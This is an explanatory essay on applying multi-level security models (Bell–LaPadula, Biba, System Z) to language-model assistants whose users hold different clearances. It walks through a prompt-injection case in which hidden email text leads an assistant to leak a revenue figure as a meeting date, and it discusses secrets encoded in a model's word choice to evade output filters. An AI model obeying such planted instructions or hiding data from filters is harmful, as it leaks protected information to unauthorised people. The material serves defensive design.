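# Multi-level security and privilege separation for AI systems whose users hold different clearances

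## Clearances, labels and the parts of an AI system

A multi-level secure computer system stores and processes information at several classifications, serves users who differ in clearance and in what they need to know, and prevents them from reaching information they lack the authority to see. The chapter *Multilevel Security Models* reproduces this definition, which the US Department of Defense gave in 1995. The US Air Force wanted such systems in the early 1970s, when many people had begun to share one mainframe. Organisations now face the same problem with AI assistants built on large language models, which learn from a great deal of text and answer questions in ordinary prose.

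Organisations usually want to run one assistant for everybody. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can expose restricted information. A company trains a model further on its internal files, which include the personnel department's pay policies. Bob, who works in another department, is allowed to use the assistant but not to open those files. When he asks a question, the assistant may give him the policies, word for word or in paraphrase. This can happen without anyone changing a permission or stealing a password, and the file server would still block him from opening the files.

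Computer security has two old methods for problems of this kind. Multi-level security attaches a label to every piece of information and compares it with the reader's clearance. Privilege separation splits a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few rights. Most of the terms used for both come from the handling of government secrets.

### Rank, compartments and need-to-know

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sorts classified information into three levels by the harm its disclosure could cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Everything below Confidential is Unclassified. A person's clearance consists of the highest level of information they may see and any compartments, which narrow their access further.

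Under the order, a reader needs a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information, so rank alone is not enough to open a file. Need to know depends on a judgement about the reader's work, which a computer cannot make each time someone opens a document. Compartments turn that judgement into a list that a computer can check. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* explains that officials attach codewords to a file, some of them for a single operation or intelligence source, and that a reader must hold every codeword on the file. The order also lets a few senior officials create special access programmes, which deliberately restrict information to a small circle of readers, when the ordinary criteria for a rank would not protect it well enough.

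Companies seldom have formal ranks, but they do have compartments, even if they don't call them that. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) uses a personnel database in which salary and medical information are separate categories. Ranking staff by seniority would not express this separation, because access to salaries does not entitle a clerk to see medical records, and a document that contains both should go only to people who may see both.

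### Subjects, objects and two kinds of control

People access data in a computer through programs. Security models therefore distinguish subjects, which are running processes, from objects, which are passive containers such as files and database rows. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), the report that began formal study of the field, describes subjects as surrogates for the users. It defines a compromise as access to information by a process that lacks either the clearance or the need-to-know.

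The distinction between user and subject matters because a subject can have fewer rights than its user. In Sandhu's account, a user called John who holds a Top Secret clearance may log in at Secret, and the process that then runs for him has only Secret rights. The same text editor can run as a Secret subject for one person and as an Unclassified subject for another. In an AI assistant, the model is the program, and a subject is that program running on one user's request. A single server may run dozens of such subjects at once, all using the same stored model.

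There are two kinds of access rules. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who else may read it, as on an ordinary office computer. Sandhu shows the weakness of this with an example in which Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the contents into his own file and give Harry access to the copy. This can happen even if Dick is loyal, because Harry may have given him a text editor that secretly makes the copy. A program that does its advertised job but also does something else like this is called a Trojan horse.

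Under mandatory access control, the system compares labels by fixed rules that neither users nor data owners can waive, so Harry's editor, running with Dick's rights, cannot pass the contents to a less cleared reader. Sandhu points out that if Harry has the same label as Tom and Dick, the mandatory rules do not stop the editor from passing the contents to him. The rules restrict only flows between different labels, which is one reason to divide information finely.

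Real systems apply both sorts. Red Hat's *Multi-Level Security (MLS)*, the documentation for a widely used version of Linux, describes a system that checks the owner's permissions first and the labels afterwards. Access requires passing both checks, so a user with Top Secret clearance still cannot read files that their owners have closed to that user. The highest clearance also does not make a user an administrator. An AI service needs the same separation between the right to see information and the right to run the system, because the engineers who maintain it may hold lower clearances than the people who use it.

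### Dominance and join

A label is a pair (r, C), where r is a rank and C is a set of compartments. The ranks stand in a fixed order: Unclassified < Confidential < Secret < Top Secret. One label dominates another when it is at least as high in rank and includes all of the other's compartments:

(r₁, C₁) dominates (r₂, C₂) exactly when r₁ ≥ r₂ and C₂ ⊆ C₁.

A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's, meaning that its rank is at least as high and it includes all of the object's compartments. In IBM's example for its AIX operating system, Top Secret with compartments A and B dominates Secret with compartment A. Two labels can also be incomparable. For example, neither Top Secret with compartment A nor Secret with compartment B dominates the other. Four ranks and n compartments give 4 × 2ⁿ possible labels, but few are used. Sandhu reports a military scheme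 with eight compartments, and so 1,024 possible labels, that had needed only 21 in practice.

The join of two labels is the label due to anything made from both:

(r₁, C₁) ⊔ (r₂, C₂) = (max(r₁, r₂), C₁ ∪ C₂).

The lowest label that dominates the labels of two documents has the higher of their ranks and the union of their compartments. Any label that dominates both must have a rank at least as high as each and contain both sets of compartments. The order in which documents are combined does not affect the result, so the rule extends to any number of them.

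An example with three documents and three users shows how this works in every part of the system. D1 is Secret and in the Crypto compartment, D2 is Secret and in the Nuclear compartment, and D3 is Unclassified and has no compartment. Ann holds Top Secret with Crypto, Ben holds Secret with Crypto and Nuclear, and Cara has no clearance.

| | D1 (Secret, {Crypto}) | D2 (Secret, {Nuclear}) | D3 (Unclassified) |
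|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (Top Secret, {Crypto}) | may read | may not read | may read |
| Ben (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) | may read | may read | may read |
| Cara (Unclassified) | may not read | may not read | may read |

Ben may read D2 and Ann may not, although Ann has the higher rank. Her Top Secret rank is high enough for a Secret document, but D2's compartments, {Nuclear}, are not a subset of hers, {Crypto}. Because neither Ann's clearance nor Ben's dominates the other, an AI service cannot use the simplest design, in which each tier of users gets everything the tier below it gets. If those tiers followed rank, Ann would be above Ben and would receive D2.

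Suppose Ben asks the assistant for a one-page summary of D1 and D2. The join of their labels is (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}), which is the same as Ben's own. Ann may not read the page, although she may read one of its two sources in full. Similarly, the Obama administration's order requires people who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information to carry its markings forward to the new document. The order also encourages authors to put a small classified portion in an addendum, so that the rest can circulate at the lowest possible level. This separation becomes harder the more an assistant blends its sources.

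The join gives the minimum label, and the correct label is sometimes higher. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that none reveals alone. For example, forty public purchase orders might together reveal the location of a secret laboratory, but the join of their labels would still be Unclassified. Combining labels cannot detect this problem, which can arise when people use language models to assemble scattered facts.

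### Where an AI system holds information

A conventional file system keeps D2 in one place, behind one check. An AI system can hold its contents in at least eight.

The base weights are the numbers that a developer sets in the model's initial training, usually on a vast and mostly public body of text. Every user's request runs through them. Fine-tuned weights result from further training on an organisation's own material. Sometimes engineers leave the base weights unchanged and store the results of further training in an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can switch on or off. Training does not store text as separate documents, and the weights contain no boundary between D1 and D2. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a model can leak information without recalling it exactly, for example by giving away the substance of a restricted policy in words that appear in no document.

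The context is the text the model works from while it answers one request, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached files. It can also include documents retrieved by a search. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system converts each stored document and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then copies the documents closest to the question into the context. A retrieved document is still a separate object with its own label until the system copies it, so it is much easier to add a check at retrieval than in the weights.

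Other stores keep data after the request ends. Long-term memory holds notes that the system saves from one conversation to use in later ones. If all users share one memory, a note about D2 from Ben's session can appear in Ann's. Caches keep earlier results so that the server need not recompute them, and requests from different users may use the same stored result. Logs record questions and answers for debugging, billing or audit. They collect material from every level in one place, and the people who read them are often technical staff who aren't cleared for any of it.

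Tools are functions that a model can call, such as a database query, a web search, or a program that sends email or runs code. They bring information into the system, as retrieval does, and also send it out.

One request can spread a document across most of this list. When Ben asks for a summary of D2, the text passes from the document store into the context, and traces of it may then remain in a cache, a log and a memory note. If the organisation later trains a model on its logs, D2 reaches the weights as well. Deleting the original file does not remove the traces left elsewhere.

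### Tiers for data and tiers for capabilities

Labels protect information, but developers and governments also divide users into tiers to limit what people can do with a model. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes an order that President Trump issued in June 2026, after advanced models, notably Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far better than people can. The order told agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation. Developers and the government can also choose "trusted partners" for early access, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. These partners can use the models' capabilities before the general public can, but they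 receive no secret information.

The two kinds of tier require different reasoning. With a data tier, the organisation knows which documents it wants to protect, and in principle it can keep D2 out of everything Ann's requests touch. A dangerous skill may not come from any protected document. A model can learn to find vulnerabilities from public code and manuals that are all Unclassified. The join of their labels is also Unclassified, so it provides no basis for restricting access, and somebody has to assess the skill itself and decide who may use it.

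The two kinds of permission also rank people differently. Cara, who has no clearance, might defend a hospital's network and have a strong case for using a model that finds weaknesses in it, while Ann's Top Secret clearance gives her no such case. A system that serves them both needs separate records of what information each may see and what each may use the system to do.

### Four ways for the separation to fail

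In the mildest case, the user is merely curious. Ann asks an innocent question about reactor sites, and the assistant, which was trained on D2 or can search it, answers from D2. She hasn't tried to trick the assistant and may never learn that she has read something forbidden. Bhatt and colleagues note that leaks like this can happen in routine work, such as drafting an email. Almost any safeguard that works most of the time will make these leaks less frequent.

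Cara is a malicious user who wants D2 and will rephrase her question all day. If a filter misses one attempt in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish probabilistic defences, which make a leak less likely, from deterministic ones, which refuse access by a fixed rule however often anyone asks. They hold that only deterministic defences can reliably keep sensitive data from unauthorised users. This is a strong position, and it matters more for Cara's case than for Ann's.

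Hostile text in a document can cause a leak even when the assistant's user is honest. In the attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe, Bob sends Alice an email that proposes a meeting. The email also contains a hidden instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that number as the date. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her files, finds a revenue of $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing odd and sends it. Checks on Alice's rights would not have stopped the leak, because she may read the revenue figure. A check on Bob's rights would have stopped it, because he was the recipient of the reply.

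The last failure is a compromised host, the machine on which the assistant runs. An intruder who controls it can copy the weights from disk, read the context from memory and collect the logs without querying the model. The service's permission checks, its filters and the refusals that developers trained into the model all run on the same machine, so the intruder can also bypass them or switch them off. Bell and LaPadula limited their study to what happens within the computer, which they called "only part of a total system", and an AI service depends just as heavily on its surroundings.

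## The Bell–LaPadula rules and what they predict for a shared model

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published the first version of their security model in March 1973 at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that did research for the US Air Force. *Security Engineering* recounts that engineers at the time who repaired one flaw in a commercial operating system soon found another, and that it turned out Trojan horses could defeat the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system, so the Pentagon had to limit that system to people with Top Secret clearance.

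Bell and LaPadula wanted definitions precise enough to support proofs. They borrowed from general systems theory and described a computer as a machine that changes state as its users make requests. In the mid-1970s, they produced a fuller version for Multics, an early time-sharing operating system.

### The state and the three rules

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, sets out the mid-1970s version compactly. Three parts of the state matter here:

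- b is the set of accesses in progress. Each is a triple (s, o, x), which means that subject s has object o open in mode x.
- M is the access matrix. The entry M[s, o] lists the modes in which s has permission to open o.
- The labels are clear(s), the subject's maximum level; cur(s), its current level; and lab(o), the label on the object.

In what follows, A ⊒ B means that A dominates B. A subject's maximum level always dominates its current level, so clear(s) ⊒ cur(s).

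The simple security property, or "no read up", applies to any mode in which the subject can view the object. It requires clear(s) ⊒ lab(o). The discretionary property requires x to appear in M[s, o], so it covers the permissions that owners give out. The star property, or "no write down", uses the current level and depends on the mode:

| Mode | What the subject can do | What the star property requires |
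|---|---|---|
| Read | view the object | cur(s) ⊒ lab(o) |
| Append | alter the object without viewing it | lab(o) ⊒ cur(s) |
| Read-write | both | cur(s) = lab(o) |

The last row follows from the other two, because two labels that dominate each other are equal. The star property sets no condition on a fourth mode, execute, in which the subject can neither view nor alter the object. McLean points out that the star property implies simple security, since clear(s) ⊒ cur(s) ⊒ lab(o). Simple security therefore adds a restriction only for subjects exempt from the star property.

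Ben's clearance is (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}), but he chooses the level of each session according to who should be able to read what he writes. To write a memo for Ann, he opens a session at (Secret, {Crypto}), which gives the memo a label that Ann's clearance dominates. In that session he can read D1 and D3 but not D2, although his clearance covers D2. To answer an email from Cara, he opens an Unclassified session, in which he can read neither D1 nor D2.

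### Why a cleared user may not write down

Simple security stops Cara from reading any file above her clearance, but it does not stop a Trojan horse. If Ben edits D2 with a text editor that Cara wrote, the editor can copy the text into an Unclassified file for her to open. Both reads are legal, so only a rule about writing can stop the leak. The star property stops it because the editor runs as Ben's subject at a level that dominates D2, so it cannot alter anything Unclassified.

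*Security Engineering* calls this rule the model's critical innovation and gives two other ways the same leak could happen. An enemy agent might take a job at a commercial software house and hide code in a product, or a program might have a bug. The rule assumes that some programs will be hostile or faulty. Nobody has to inspect the editor, because the operating system blocks the copy whatever the editor does.

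This assumption fits a language model. Nobody has inspected its weights and confirmed what it will do with D2. It may also follow instructions an outsider has hidden in a document, as in the email attack Bhatt and colleagues describe. A rule that works on unexamined programs is therefore more useful here than one that relies on the program behaving correctly.

### The Basic Security Theorem

A state is secure if every access in b satisfies all three rules. The Basic Security Theorem gives conditions under which a system that starts in a secure state never leaves the secure states. Every action that the system can take must meet two conditions:

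1. Any access that the action adds to b satisfies the rules under the labels and permissions that hold afterwards.
2. If the action changes labels or permissions so that an access already in progress would break a rule, the action also ends that access.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in a secure state, and take any access that exists after the next action. If the access is new, it satisfies the rules by the first condition. If it is old, it satisfied the rules before the action, and it must still satisfy them, because the second condition requires the action to remove any access that no longer does. So the next state is secure, and by induction so is every later state. The converse also holds, because an action that breaks either condition leaves a forbidden access in place.

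Engineers can therefore check each kind of request once, rather than every possible sequence of requests. The theorem covers only the accesses recorded in b. If a Secret process slows the machine and an Unclassified process measures the delay, information passes through a covert channel that b does not record. Noninterference, a later and stricter definition of security, covers some covert channels.

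### Labels that move and subjects with an exemption

The rules as given make a user choose a level before starting work. Under a high-water mark the system chooses instead. A session starts low, and each time it reads an object the system raises its level:

new cur(s) = cur(s) ⊔ lab(o), provided that clear(s) dominates the result.

ADEPT-50, a system for IBM mainframes, used a version of this in 1967–68, before Bell and LaPadula began their work. *Security Engineering* gives an example of the problems it causes. A process that has read Secret Crypto material opens a file marked Top Secret Daffodil. Everything the process creates from then on is labelled Top Secret Crypto Daffodil, and it can no longer write to its own temporary files, which are labelled Secret Crypto. Programmers have to rewrite much ordinary software before it can run under such rules.

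Lowering an object's label can release the object's contents. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, distinguishes strong tranquility, under which object labels never change after the initial state, from weak tranquility, under which they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks. Multics used something close to the weak form. According to the *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a label stayed the same until somebody used privilege to change it or returned the object to the system, which for most objects meant deleting it.

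Some work cannot be done under the star property. An intelligence analyst may need to paste a satellite photograph from a Top Secret compartment into a Secret assessment for commanders in the field. The part of an operating system that manages memory has to read and write at every level. The model therefore exempts some subjects, called trusted subjects, from the star property. Bell says that trusted subjects arose from difficulties in an early MITRE project to build a secure version of Unix, where the original star property proved too simple.

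His 1988 notation allows the exemption to be partial. Each subject has a highest level at which it may view and a lowest level at which it may alter. These levels are the same for an ordinary subject, but a trusted subject's viewing level is above its altering level. The gap shows how far down the subject could carry information if it misbehaved.

Somebody has to establish that a trusted subject doesn't abuse the gap. This is hard even for a simple job like releasing the photograph, because a malicious program could have hidden a secret in the image for an accomplice to recover later. *Security Engineering* reports that downgrading software may therefore reformat text and compress images to discard fine detail, so that little survives except what a person can see. Purple Penelope, a British defence wrapper for Windows NT, let users decide when to put a lower label on their work, but they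 had to confirm each release through a screen that no other program could operate, and the system kept a record.

### System Z

The theorem's two conditions concern the state that an action leads to and place no limit on relabelling. McLean used that gap to build a counterexample called System Z, which has only one kind of action. When a subject requests any access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest label, enters the permission in M and adds the access to b.

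Suppose Cara asks to read D2. System Z relabels D2 as Unclassified, gives her permission and opens the file. The state is secure by definition, because an Unclassified subject is reading an Unclassified object with permission. Every state that follows is also secure by definition, even though everybody can read everything.

McLean concluded that a secure system cannot be defined by secure states alone. He also denied that the theorem supports the definition, because the same induction would work if "secure" meant that subjects may read up. To fix the definition, he proposed conditions on actions. An action may not change both labels and accesses, and it may change a label only if the accesses in progress remain legal. He admitted that this was still too lax, since it would let someone lower a file's label whenever nobody had the file open.

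Bell replied that the model was an engineering abstraction of three chosen aspects of security and was never presented as covering the rest. He said anyone who objects to System Z can add tranquility, which the 1973 report had included. McLean had anticipated this answer. The mid-1970s version omits tranquility, and one of its Multics rules changes labels. Bell also described a case in which a mass downgrade like System Z's is right. Forward observers carry a computer that, when capture is imminent, overwrites every file and then marks everything Unclassified. The model is too coarse to represent the overwriting, so it shows only the downgrade. Bell agreed that the theorem justifies nothing and shows only that security carries over from one state to the next.

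Bell and McLean therefore agree on the mathematics. Bell has the better case on what the model was for, and McLean on how people had been using it, since US government evaluation criteria treated the star property as sufficient to stop Trojan horses. Either way, the theorem is useless to a builder unless someone also controls relabelling. A company that trains a model on D2 and registers the new weights as Unclassified has downgraded one file, as System Z downgrades all of them, and every later check will pass, including Cara's.

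### Writing up and Biba's integrity rules

The star property permits appending to files at a higher level. Unless the access matrix forbids it, Cara may add lines to a Secret file that she cannot read, even if the lines are false, because no secret reaches her. The confidentiality rules prevent the system from telling her whether the addition succeeded, because an acknowledgement would carry information down.

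Kenneth Biba addressed the corruption problem in the 1970s with a second set of labels that rank subjects and objects by reliability. A subject may read only from its own integrity level or higher, and may write only to its own level or lower. *Security Engineering* gives the nickname "Bell-LaPadula upside down" and the example of a heart monitor whose users can read its calibration data but not alter it. The counterpart of the high-water mark is a low-water mark, under which an object is only as reliable as the least reliable thing that went into it. LOMAC, a Linux extension, applies this to running programs. It drops a program to low integrity when the program receives network traffic, so an attacker who then takes over the program cannot change the password file.

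An organisation that wants to protect both confidentiality and integrity needs two labels per object. With a single label, the confidentiality rule would let a subject read only objects at or below its own level, and the integrity rule would let it read only objects at or above that level, so it could read only objects at exactly its own level.

The gap that Biba addresses matters in practice for an assistant. If Cara appends a hidden instruction to a file that Ben's session later reads, the star property still prevents the session from sending D2 down to her, but it does not prevent the instruction from spoiling Ben's answer or causing the session to delete files at Ben's level. Designers of AI agents now track both confidentiality and integrity labels.

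### From files to a language model

Bell divides the use of a security model into two steps. The first is faithful representation, which means describing the real system in the model's terms without omitting a relevant transition. The second is analysis. A mistake in the representation makes the analysis useless, so the representation deserves as much scrutiny as the proofs.

We treat a training run as a subject that reads documents and writes a weights file, and each request as a separate subject that runs at the level of the user's session. A request reads the weights, the prompt and the context, and writes a reply and perhaps a memory note. Everything these subjects read or write is an object, and we assume that no subject is exempt from the rules.

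One short derivation then does most of the work. Suppose a subject s reads objects o₁ to oₖ and alters an object p, all at one current level. The star property gives lab(p) ⊒ cur(s), and cur(s) ⊒ lab(oᵢ) for every i. So lab(p) dominates each of the input labels. The join is the lowest label that does so, and therefore

lab(p) ⊒ lab(o₁) ⊔ … ⊔ lab(oₖ).

The star property prevents leaks only if a subject's level stays fixed for as long as the subject retains what it read. Taken literally, the property covers only accesses in progress, so a process could read D2, close it, drop to Unclassified and write out what it had read from memory. McLean could find only one interpretation that made sense, in which a process retains information until its current level changes and then erases it. A language-model server can be built this way by clearing the context completely after Ben's request, so that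 nothing from it remains when the server starts on Ann's.

A process that computes an AI model's replies is viewing the model's weights, because the replies depend on them. A vendor might argue that no rule applies because Cara only executes the weights file and never opens it. But in Bell–LaPadula, execute means an access that reveals nothing of the file's contents, so computing replies doesn't qualify.

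### Prediction 1: weights carry the join of their training data

If a company fine-tunes a model on D1, D2 and D3, the derivation gives the new weights a label of at least (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}). Who may use the model then depends on what went into it:

| Training documents | Lowest label for the weights | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | (Unclassified, ∅) | yes | yes | yes |
| D1 and D3 | (Secret, {Crypto}) | yes | yes | no |
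| D1, D2 and D3 | (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) | no | yes | no |

Adding D2 to the training text bars Ann from using the model, although she has the highest rank of the three. A single page of D2 in a million pages of training text raises the model's label as much as a million pages of D2 would.

Given the mapping, it is a theorem that the rules require this label. Bell–LaPadula labels depend on where information could have flowed, whether or not it did, so the weights may carry this label even if they hold nothing recoverable from D2. To give them a lower label, an engineer has to show that the training run kept D2's contents out of the weights, which amounts to showing that the training run is a trusted subject.

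If the company instead trains an adapter on D2 and leaves the base weights unchanged, the base stays Unclassified and the adapter takes the label (Secret, {Nuclear}). The join of the two labels applies only to requests that use both, so Cara can still use the base on its own.

### Prediction 2: a reply carries the join of weights, prompt and context

A request reads three kinds of object and writes one, so

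lab(reply) ⊒ lab(weights) ⊔ lab(prompt) ⊔ lab(context).

Suppose the assistant runs on public weights and Ben asks an unclassified question about D2, and a search adds D2 to the context. The reply must be labeled at least (Secret, {Nuclear}). If Ben's session runs at his full clearance, the star property raises the label to (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}), even though nothing from the Crypto compartment went into the reply. A well-designed system therefore runs each request at the join of its inputs' labels.

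If Ben is given the weights trained on all three documents and asks for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" is labeled (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}), and he may not forward it to Cara. The label is absurd for this reply, but it exists for replies in which the model has hidden a fact from D2 in the choice or order of its words, where a reader checking the text would find nothing wrong.

Like the first prediction, the formula is a theorem, but it depends more on a complete record of what is in the context. If the designer overlooks any part of the context, such as a saved memory or the result of a tool call, the reply's label is too low and no check detects the error.

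### Prediction 3: memory shared across tiers is a write-down

Suppose Ben's session appends notes to a memory store m and Cara's session reads from it. The append requires lab(m) ⊒ cur(Ben), and the read requires cur(Cara) ⊒ lab(m). Dominance is transitive, so together they require cur(Cara) ⊒ cur(Ben). This is false whenever Ben is working above Unclassified, so no label for m makes both accesses legal in that case. If an administrator marks m Unclassified so that everyone can use it, such an append violates the rules.

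Ann and Ben, working at their full clearances, cannot share notes in either direction, because neither clearance dominates the other. They can share both ways if both open sessions at (Secret, {Crypto}), because two-way sharing requires equal levels. Cara's notes may go up to Ben, which is useful to him but also lets her plant instructions in them.

This prediction depends the least on the mapping of all five. The proof assumes only that the memory is a single object and uses no properties of language models. The same reasoning applies to a store of past answers that the server reuses, and to conversation logs if their readers have lower clearances than the people in the conversations. A designer can avoid the violation by keeping one store per label. Ben's session then reads every store that its level dominates and writes only to the store at its own level.

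### Prediction 4: labels creep upward until few users remain

A designer who wants a single memory might apply the high-water mark to it, raising its label to cover each new note. On Monday the assistant saves a note drawn from D3, and all three users can read the memory. On Tuesday Ann's session adds a note from a Top Secret Crypto cable. The label becomes (Top Secret, {Crypto}), and Ben and Cara lose access. On Wednesday Ben's session adds a note from D2, which raises the label to (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}). No user's clearance dominates that label, so none of them can read the memory.

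The label can never fall unless a trusted subject lowers it, because the join of two labels always dominates both. Each increase must raise the rank or add a compartment, so with four ranks and n compartments the label can rise at most n + 3 times. With eight compartments, eleven documents could take a store from the lowest label to the highest.

How far the label rises depends on the workload and the design. A server with fixed weights that erases its context after every request returns to the label of its weights each time. The label rises quickly for an assistant with a shared memory, or when a company trains each new model on the previous year's conversations. Under strict tranquility, the only remedy is the one Multics offered for most objects, which is to delete the object and create a new one. For weights, that means retraining without the sensitive documents.

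Experience with older systems supports the prediction. *Security Engineering* reports that systems that raise labels automatically chronically tend to overclassify. It also describes compartmented mode workstations, on which intelligence analysts worked at several levels at once. The original plan to use floating labels on these workstations failed because the labels rose too far and too fast when the system tracked every flow, and missed some flows when they rose more slowly.

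The closest precedent for a shared model is the licence server, a program that authorises other programs to run. When a highly cleared user starts licensed software, the operating system reclassifies the licence server as High and then blocks everyone with a lower clearance from using it. Administrators could run a separate server for each level, use the software at one level only, or install a server that handles all levels and therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure breaks the security policy. An organisation with one language model has the same three options.

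### Prediction 5: serving lower users then needs a trusted subject

Suppose the organisation keeps one model, with weights at (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}), and wants it to answer Ann and Cara. By the second prediction, every reply carries at least that label, so neither of them may read it. The rules therefore let the model serve them only as a trusted subject that views at (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) and writes at (Secret, {Crypto}) for Ann and at Unclassified for Cara.

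The other half is a judgement that no one can yet show a language model deserves the exemption. They would have to show that no prompt Cara might write would produce a reply that reveals anything about D1 or D2. Older trusted subjects did narrow jobs in code that an evaluator could read, yet *Security Engineering* says that too much software still received the exemption, which raised the cost of evaluation and lowered confidence in the result. A language model accepts any text, can be asked to do any task and has no specification to check its weights against. Even if it is trained to refuse Cara's questions about reactors, tests only provide evidence about the prompts that testers tried, and an exemption requires evidence about every prompt she might write.

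Placing a filter after the model moves the exemption to the filter. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter that judges meaning from the output alone cannot be reliable if the model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, since a sentence that looks harmless may be an encoded secret. The proof assumes that the model follows such instructions accurately, and it does not cover methods that examine the model's internals. It therefore does not rule out a trusted language model, and a future proof about some restricted kind of model could overturn this prediction without affecting the other four.

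Until then, the practical course is to give the exemption to a short program that looks up Cara's clearance and loads only the weights and documents that her level dominates. The language model then runs as an ordinary untrusted subject, and its behaviour cannot breach the access rules because it never receives D2.

### Two adaptations of the rules

Glukhov and colleagues add an access-control framework of their own in an appendix, which they present as an extension of Bell–LaPadula and Biba. Users and language models are subjects. Tools, such as a code interpreter or an email service, execute instructions, and files are objects. A language model counts as both subject and tool, because it gives instructions and also carries them out, and it cannot reliably tell data from instructions. Each entity has a level in a single ranked order. The main rules for reading and writing compare with the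 older models as follows:

| | Bell–LaPadula | Biba | Glukhov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read from | same level or lower | same level or higher | same level or higher |
| May write to | same level or higher | same level or lower | same level or lower |
| Information moves | up | down | down |

The framework therefore restricts information flow in the same direction as Biba, as its designers acknowledge, although two of its rules have Bell–LaPadula names. Its levels measure trust. Another rule lets a tool execute instructions only from subjects at or above the tool's level, so text from an untrusted web page cannot operate the email service. If an organisation used clearances as the levels, it would get the reverse of what it wanted, because Cara, at the lowest level, would be allowed to read D2.

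The appendix says the rules adapt easily to confidentiality, and suggests that subjects might then prompt objects or tools at the same level or higher. This is right for tools, because prompting a tool sends information to it, but it looks like a mistake for objects. Prompting an object requests its data, and a confidentiality rule must limit such requests to objects at the same level or lower. Representing Ann and Ben would also require replacing the single ranked order with labels that include compartments.

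Strict rules of this kind block much useful work, so the framework lets information cross levels if it fits an approved template, such as a sentence with blanks for a sender, a topic and a date. A template stops an outsider from issuing commands by email. It protects less well against leaks, because a blank can contain a secret. In Bhatt and colleagues' email attack, the revenue figure left the company encoded as a meeting date, which would fit the date blank.

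Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, made the opposite choice of direction. Enclawed is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects one person's messaging apps to language models. It is meant for banks, hospitals, defence contractors and similar organisations. Metere compared several access-control models and chose Bell–LaPadula for five reasons:

1. The regulations that these organisations follow are concerned first with disclosure.
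2. Dominance and join are simple calculations on numbers and sets, and so are easier to verify than the alternatives.
3. Hospitals, banks and governments already sort information into tiers.
4. The host program enforces the rules, and add-on modules cannot override them.
5. Designers can add Biba's rules later on a separate scale.

The second reason is the strongest because it limits the component that everyone must trust to a few lines of code. The first is disputable once an assistant can use tools. Glukhov and colleagues, who had hidden instructions in mind, judged integrity the more practical concern in most settings. Metere leaves integrity labels to future work.

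Enclawed's labels have a rank, a set of compartments and a set of caveats about where information may be released, but the dominance formula uses only the rank and compartments. An organisation can pick one of five ready-made sets of ranks or supply its own. The strict version rejects unsigned modules and blocks outside connections by default.

Metere's design does not have to separate Ann, Ben and Cara, because it assumes a single user who holds the organisation's highest tier. This is the licence-server remedy of running the software at one level, and it avoids the fourth and fifth predictions because there are no lower users to serve. Metere's 95 attack tests include forged signatures, blocked network traffic and prompt injection, but they cannot test for leaks between users because the design has only one. To use it for all three people, a company would need to run a separate gateway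 for each, with weights and documents that match that person's label.

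## Training on data from several levels

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Some models already ran on classified networks and answered questions about documents there, but had not been trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a summary of the report, says that training would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models. The companies would train copies of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. Officials meant to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

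These precautions protect secrets from outsiders, but Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more concerned about insiders. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports his argument that a single model used by the whole department could give people information above their clearance. In the running example, an accredited data centre would keep D2 from a foreign spy but not from Ann, who works inside it and lacks the Nuclear compartment. The same problem follows from the Bell–LaPadula rules, under which the label on the weights is the join of the labels on all the training documents.

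Most of the Pentagon's announcements since then concern the use of models rather than their training. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, covering deployment on classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). On 30 June the department's chief AI officer said he wanted to take GenAI.mil, its in-house assistant, to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The closest thing to the March plan is commercial. Leidos, a defence contractor, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, are offering classified cloud services that include training and fine-tuning (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*), but their announcement doesn't show that any agency has accepted the offer. As of early October 2026, public reporting does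 not establish whether training on classified data has begun or whether the Pentagon has dropped the idea.

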